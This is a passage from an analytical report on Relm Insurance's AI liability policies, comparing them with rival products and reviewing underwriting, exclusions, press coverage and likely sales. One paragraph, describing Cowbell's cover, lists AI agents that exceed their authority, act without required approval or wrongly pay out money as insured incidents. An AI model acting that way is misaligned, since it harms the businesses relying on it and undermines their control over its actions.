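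Reviewing applicants one at a time does little about this, since all 60 customers could have excellent governance and still use the same model. The insurer has to count how many of them depend on each provider, and either limit what it will pay for a single event or stop accepting customers who use the same model. Davey said in the sponsored interview that Relm uses comparable data to understand aggregation, but Relm has published no such limit.

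The issue is most pressing for RESCAAI, which appears to cover losses from failures of upstream model providers. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude these losses because they consider this kind of accumulation uninsurable at present. A technology provider's outage in November 2025 may have cost businesses between $5 billion and $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Relm could keep its share of such a loss small with low limits and long waiting periods, but the policy would then be worth less to the customer.

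### Can an insurer trust what it is told?

Joerg Proeve, a consultant and former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance agency, doubts that governance reviews are enough. In *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026), he recalls that cyber insurers used to ask applicants whether they had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Applicants said yes, but half the time they had not set it up properly. Insurers began to verify the answers only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. The think tank CSIS goes further in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, arguing that cyber insurance never developed the means to verify and discipline risk.

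Proeve does not name Relm, but his objection applies to several of Relm's checks. An applicant can answer "yes" to "Does a person review the system's decisions?" as easily as to the question about logins. Some evidence suggests that underwriters are too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their policyholders' management of AI risk adequate, and another in which only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people about different things, so the gap is only suggestive.

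AI risks are also harder to verify than cyber risks. From outside, an insurer can scan a company's network for open ports and malware, but it cannot see what an AI agent has permission to do or who must approve its payments. Customers may refuse to share internal data in case the insurer uses it to dispute a claim. Proeve adds that insurers have a reason not to look, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it could be liable itself.

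Instead of studying lawsuits, insurers could connect to customers' AI systems and stress-test them. An executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re described these two options to an industry panel, The Royal Gazette reported. But Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that current tests were not designed for underwriting (Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Most are benchmarks, which score a model on fixed tasks. A model that answers 95% of medical questions correctly may still do badly when a patient describes symptoms vaguely, and an insurer pays for the failures. Some models are also unavailable to outside testers. Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, gives the example of Mythos, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations.

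Relm says it wants regular testing and audits, which partly answers both objections. These can provide more evidence than a ticked box, and a test of the customer's own system on its actual work is more informative than a general benchmark. If a hospital measures every month how often its diagnostic tool misses a disease in its own patients, an underwriter learns something about the likely number of claims. Trout and colleagues similarly propose using test scores in pricing until better loss data exist.

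The reply depends on who runs the tests and how Relm uses the results. A customer that tests its own product benefits from a good score, and Proeve argues that an insurer that runs the tests isn't independent either. He has seen no public demonstration that test scores predict how often claims occur or how much they cost. Relm hasn't said whether its underwriters read full test reports or accept a summary, and there is no public data on how many applicants it rejects.

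### New policies or a new class of insurance?

Davey does not think AI needs its own class of insurance. She expects insurers to adapt existing products to cover AI expressly, and wants underwriters in each affected line to learn about the technology instead of leaving it to a separate team. She calls AI a subset of cyber risk, though her own list of affected lines extends beyond cyber to product liability and bodily injury. An AXA XL report supports her broader point with scenarios of a deepfake fraud, a data breach, a defective output and an outage at an AI provider, which each involve different policies, according to Hinton (2026) in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*.

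The designs of Relm's three AI policies are mostly consistent with her view, despite their names. NOVAAI extends an older Relm policy, and PONTAAI uses the long-established DIC structure. RESCAAI fits her view least well. It combines two old kinds of insurance, business interruption and recall, but covers losses only when AI is involved, so the customer has to show that AI caused the loss.

Relm's later fintech policy is better evidence that it follows Davey's approach. In July 2025, Relm launched OMEGAFINTECH for digital banks, crypto exchanges and similar companies (Relm Insurance, 2025). It combines "Tech and AI liability" with cyber, professional liability, crime and management liability cover in one policy. In the sponsored interview, Davey said it does not matter whether a claim arises from a staff error, a technical failure or an attack. If a bank's automated system wrongly refuses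 a loan, the bank does not have to prove whether the model or an employee was at fault before one of its insurers accepts the claim.

A policy that doesn't require anyone to establish whether AI caused a loss is simpler for the customer, but it could make AI risks harder to price because the insurer may never record which losses AI caused. Relm would still have to investigate causes, at its own expense, to build the loss history it now lacks.

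## How did the trade press, brokers and the market respond?

The trade press covered the launch within a week but did little to test Relm's claims. The reports in The Royal Gazette, Reinsurance News and Insurance Business quote nobody outside the company. No broker appears to have published an opinion of the policies, and several later surveys of AI insurance don't mention Relm. Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI, as Relm expected, and competitors have launched similar products.

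### The coverage in January 2025

The Royal Gazette reported the launch on 14 January. It described the three types of policy without naming them, quoted Ziolkowski and Davey from the announcement, and repeated Relm's passage on regulation almost word for word. It left out the other three problems that Relm had named, including silent AI. On the same day The Bradford Era, a local newspaper in Pennsylvania, carried Relm's press release under the label "Hand-out" rather than reporting on the launch itself.

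Intelligent Insurer's *Relm launches trio of AI insurance products* (2025) followed on 15 January and described the policies as cover for companies that use AI. That description fits PONTAAI and RESCAAI better than NOVAAI, whose buyers sell AI.

*Relm launches new insurance solutions for AI liability* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2025), published on 17 January by the trade site Reinsurance News, gives a fuller summary. It lists the buyers and covers of each policy and attributes the advice on who should buy them to Relm. It follows Relm's announcement closely, even repeating the mistake of listing "AI regulatory liability cover" twice under NOVAAI. Relm had written that the existing policies of PONTAAI's buyers "may exclude AI", but the article changed this to "likely don't cover" it, which makes Relm's case sound stronger.

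Insurance Business added its own reporting on 20 January, when Snape interviewed Ziolkowski. Ziolkowski explained how Relm had researched the policies and described silent AI from the insurer's side, as liability policies that pay unintentionally because someone failed to vet an AI system or a business partner. The announcement had stressed the customer's uncertainty. Snape also reported that Relm grew by 85% in 2024 and doubled its staff. The growth figure covers the whole company in the year before the AI policies went on sale, so it doesn't measure demand for them.

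These articles confirm that Relm launched the policies and show how it described them, but none endorses the cover. Later coverage relied on the same material. *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, October 2025), written for a risk managers' association, describes Relm by quoting its website and Ziolkowski's launch statement.

### What brokers have said

Brokers' opinions matter because customers can buy from Relm Insurance only through licensed brokers. Relm publishes articles for brokers, including one on how RESCAAI can safeguard "your clients' operations", but these are sales material and don't show what brokers think.

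The closest thing to a broker's comment comes from WTW, one of the largest brokers. *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (Lior, Madhok and Calam, 2025) summarises research that WTW carried out with Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University. It mentions Relm in one neutral sentence, which says that the company announced three AI policies in January 2025. It covers some competitors in more detail. For example, it describes what Armilla, a specialist in AI insurance, examines before insuring a model.

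Other brokers have discussed the demand for AI insurance without mentioning Relm. In The Royal Gazette's *AI liability a new frontier for insurers*, Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re said clients of the group's retail brokers were asking for AI liability cover. Some had just handed much of their work to a chatbot and wanted protection if its answers were wrong. Those clients resemble PONTAAI's intended buyers, but Scarratt did not say how many there were or what they bought.

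Brokers have to keep working with insurers and may prefer to give clients their opinions of a policy privately, so the lack of public comment isn't necessarily a bad sign.

### Why some surveys omit Relm

*The Evolving Landscape of AI Insurance* (Lior, 2025), published in an American Bar Association journal in October 2025, describes PONTAAI and RESCAAI in terms close to Relm's own. Its survey also includes Vouch and Testudo, two American start-ups.

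Other surveys leave Relm out. Reuters' *Affirmative AI insurers expand their offerings* (2025) discusses the first companies offering standalone AI insurance and names Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo. In 2026 Joerg Proeve wrote in Insurance Thought Leadership that the market was small enough to name "the entire first cohort". He listed Munich Re, Armilla, AIUC, Testudo, Corgi and Cowbell.

The most systematic survey, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public documents up to May 2026. Fourteen of the 26 expressly cover AI, and none of those is Relm's.

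Different definitions explain some of this. Reuters was writing about standalone products, while NOVAAI combines AI cover with cyber insurance and PONTAAI depends on the policy beneath it. But Proeve included Corgi, which only adds AI cover to other policies. Leung and colleagues also included additions to cyber policies, and counted a risk as covered if the insurer's public description named it. Relm's descriptions name copyright infringement and discrimination, so its policies seem to meet that test.

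Relm may be less visible than other insurers. According to Leung and colleagues, MGAs that write on Lloyd's-backed or similar paper dominate the market for express AI cover, so a researcher who started with Lloyd's could easily miss a Bermuda insurer known mainly for cryptocurrency cover.

Relm's policies may also have sold poorly, but the omissions are weak evidence of that. Reuters included Testudo when it was still planning to launch its cover, and Leung and colleagues did not select products by sales.

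### AI exclusions since the launch

Relm's argument for PONTAAI, that existing liability policies might exclude AI, has become more convincing since January 2025, at least in the United States. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office introduced a standard exclusion for commercial general liability policies. According to Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. PONTAAI lists bodily injury, property damage and personal injury among its eight heads of liability.

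Any American insurer that uses the office's forms can choose to add the exclusion. Some insurers have written broader ones. Leung and colleagues describe an "absolute" AI exclusion that W. R. Berkley filed in late 2025 for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. They judged that it excludes 39 of their 55 threats and that the standard exclusion excludes only three, although they warn that the standard one probably excludes more in practice.

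It is less clear how many customers these exclusions affect, because there is no public count of the states that have approved them or the policies that contain them. S&P Global reported requests by AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, not approvals. Leung and colleagues say Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia have also filed exclusions, but note that the wordings filed in each state are not always public.

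The trade press thinks AI exclusions are spreading. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, told brokers in November that exclusions were appearing in general liability and E&O policies and that most clients had not checked. Many other policies still don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described a divided market with no clear standard, where policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over cyber and E&O claims.

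Cyber insurers, by contrast, have been adding cover for AI. Leung and colleagues record that AXA XL introduced generative AI cover as an addition to its cyber policy in October 2024, before Relm's launch, and that Coalition put AI cover into its basic cyber policy in 2025. Howard Panensky, a lawyer, told Reuters that cyber insurers find it difficult to exclude AI because the market is "soft", meaning that they compete hard for customers. NOVAAI therefore competes with ordinary cyber policies that already cover some AI risks, and a buyer may need it mainly for claims over failed products.

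### How the rivals compare

The table compares NOVAAI and PONTAAI with five rivals. The trigger is the event that makes a policy pay.

| Product | Intended buyer | Trigger | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOVAAI | Companies that build or sell AI | Failure of an AI product or service, and other listed events | None |
| PONTAAI | Users or developers whose liability policies may exclude AI | A listed type of AI liability that the policy beneath does not cover | None |
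| Armilla's AI liability policy | Developers and users of AI | Errors by AI models and failures of AI agents | $25 million |
| AIUC's AI liability policy | Companies whose AI agents pass its audit | Agent failures, such as false answers or leaked data | $50 million |
| Testudo's AI liability policy | Mid-sized businesses that use AI | Liability from using AI | None |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Mainly sellers of AI | A model performs worse than guaranteed | No general figure |
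| Cowbell's AI liability policy | Small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents | An "AI Incident" | None stated at launch |

The limits come from Leung and colleagues, who relied on public materials. They are the most each insurer advertises, and a particular customer may get less. A company that needs $20 million of cover can still see that Armilla and AIUC might provide it, but it would have to ask whether Relm could.

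With AiSure, unlike NOVAAI, the seller of an AI model guarantees its performance to customers, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Suppose a developer guarantees a bank that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, but it catches only 90% and the bank loses an extra $400,000. If the guarantee covers that loss, the bank only has to show that the software missed the target. Under a liability policy such as NOVAAI, the bank would normally have to claim against the developer, and the two might argue over whether 90% was a failure.

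Armilla sells both a performance warranty for developers and liability insurance for developers and users. Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners told Weldon that the warranty is "very different" from typical E&O insurance, where a customer has to sue the technology provider to benefit from the cover.

NOVAAI's closest rival may be Vanguard AI, which Armilla launched with the insurer Chaucer in early 2026. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2026), it coordinates Chaucer's cyber and Tech E&O cover with Armilla's separate AI liability insurance. Relm had offered a similar combination a year earlier. NOVAAI also lists deepfake crime. Only three of the products Leung and colleagues surveyed expressly covered deepfake fraud, though they cite a companion study of 3,054 AI incidents in which it was the most common recent threat. They point out that a policy may pay for the response to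 a deepfake while cover for the stolen money depends on a separate crime policy, so a buyer would need to check which of these NOVAAI covers.

None of the rivals in the table advertises a DIC structure like PONTAAI's. A standalone AI policy can avoid some disputes over which insurer pays first, although it may still overlap with other insurance.

Relm also insures a wider range of companies than Testudo, which chose to insure businesses that use AI but not those that develop it. Testudo's chief executive told Reuters that businesses using AI were struggling most with the risks, and that insuring them and not developers would help Testudo control aggregation risk. Relm takes on that risk when it sells NOVAAI to a model developer.

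Cowbell's policy, announced on 10 November 2026, combines features of all three Relm products. An "AI Incident" includes an AI tool that exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, leaks data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists cover for money that an AI agent wrongly pays out and for usage charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop. Relm's public lists include neither. Cowbell also covers claims for discrimination, copyright infringement, bodily injury and property damage, but its published list does not include lost income, which RESCAAI covers.

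Cowbell's cover starts on 1 January 2027. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reported that wholesale brokers would offer it on a "non-admitted" basis, meaning that the insurer has no ordinary licence in the customer's state. Customers of non-admitted insurers usually have less protection if the insurer fails. The policy is separate from Prime One, Cowbell's cyber product for larger companies, which launched in April with limits of up to $10 million (Cowbell, 2026).

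*Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) and *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) both connect new products to the gaps that exclusions leave. The second article describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk. In January 2025, Relm made the same argument about gaps, but it now faces competitors that also offer to reduce the risk.

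### Evidence of sales

Relm has not published how many NOVAAI, PONTAAI and RESCAAI policies it has sold or whether anyone has made a claim. Its website still listed all three in 2026, with the same roles as at launch, and it has announced no changes to their cover. Relm therefore appears not to have withdrawn them, but the listing is not evidence that anyone has bought them.

Missing claims data is normal in this market. Leung and colleagues found that none of the AI insurance products they studied had published figures on how its claims developed over time. Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability cover for less than two years, and Munich Re, which has insured AI since 2018, does not publish aiSure's losses separately.

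Sales are probably small for every insurer. Proeve called the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial" in Insurance Thought Leadership. The consultancy Deloitte forecasts that global AI insurance premiums will grow by 80% a year, to about $4.7 billion a year by 2032, according to Lior. Working backwards at that rate gives a world market of about $77 million in 2025. If Relm had won 5% of that market, its AI policies would have brought in less than $4 million.
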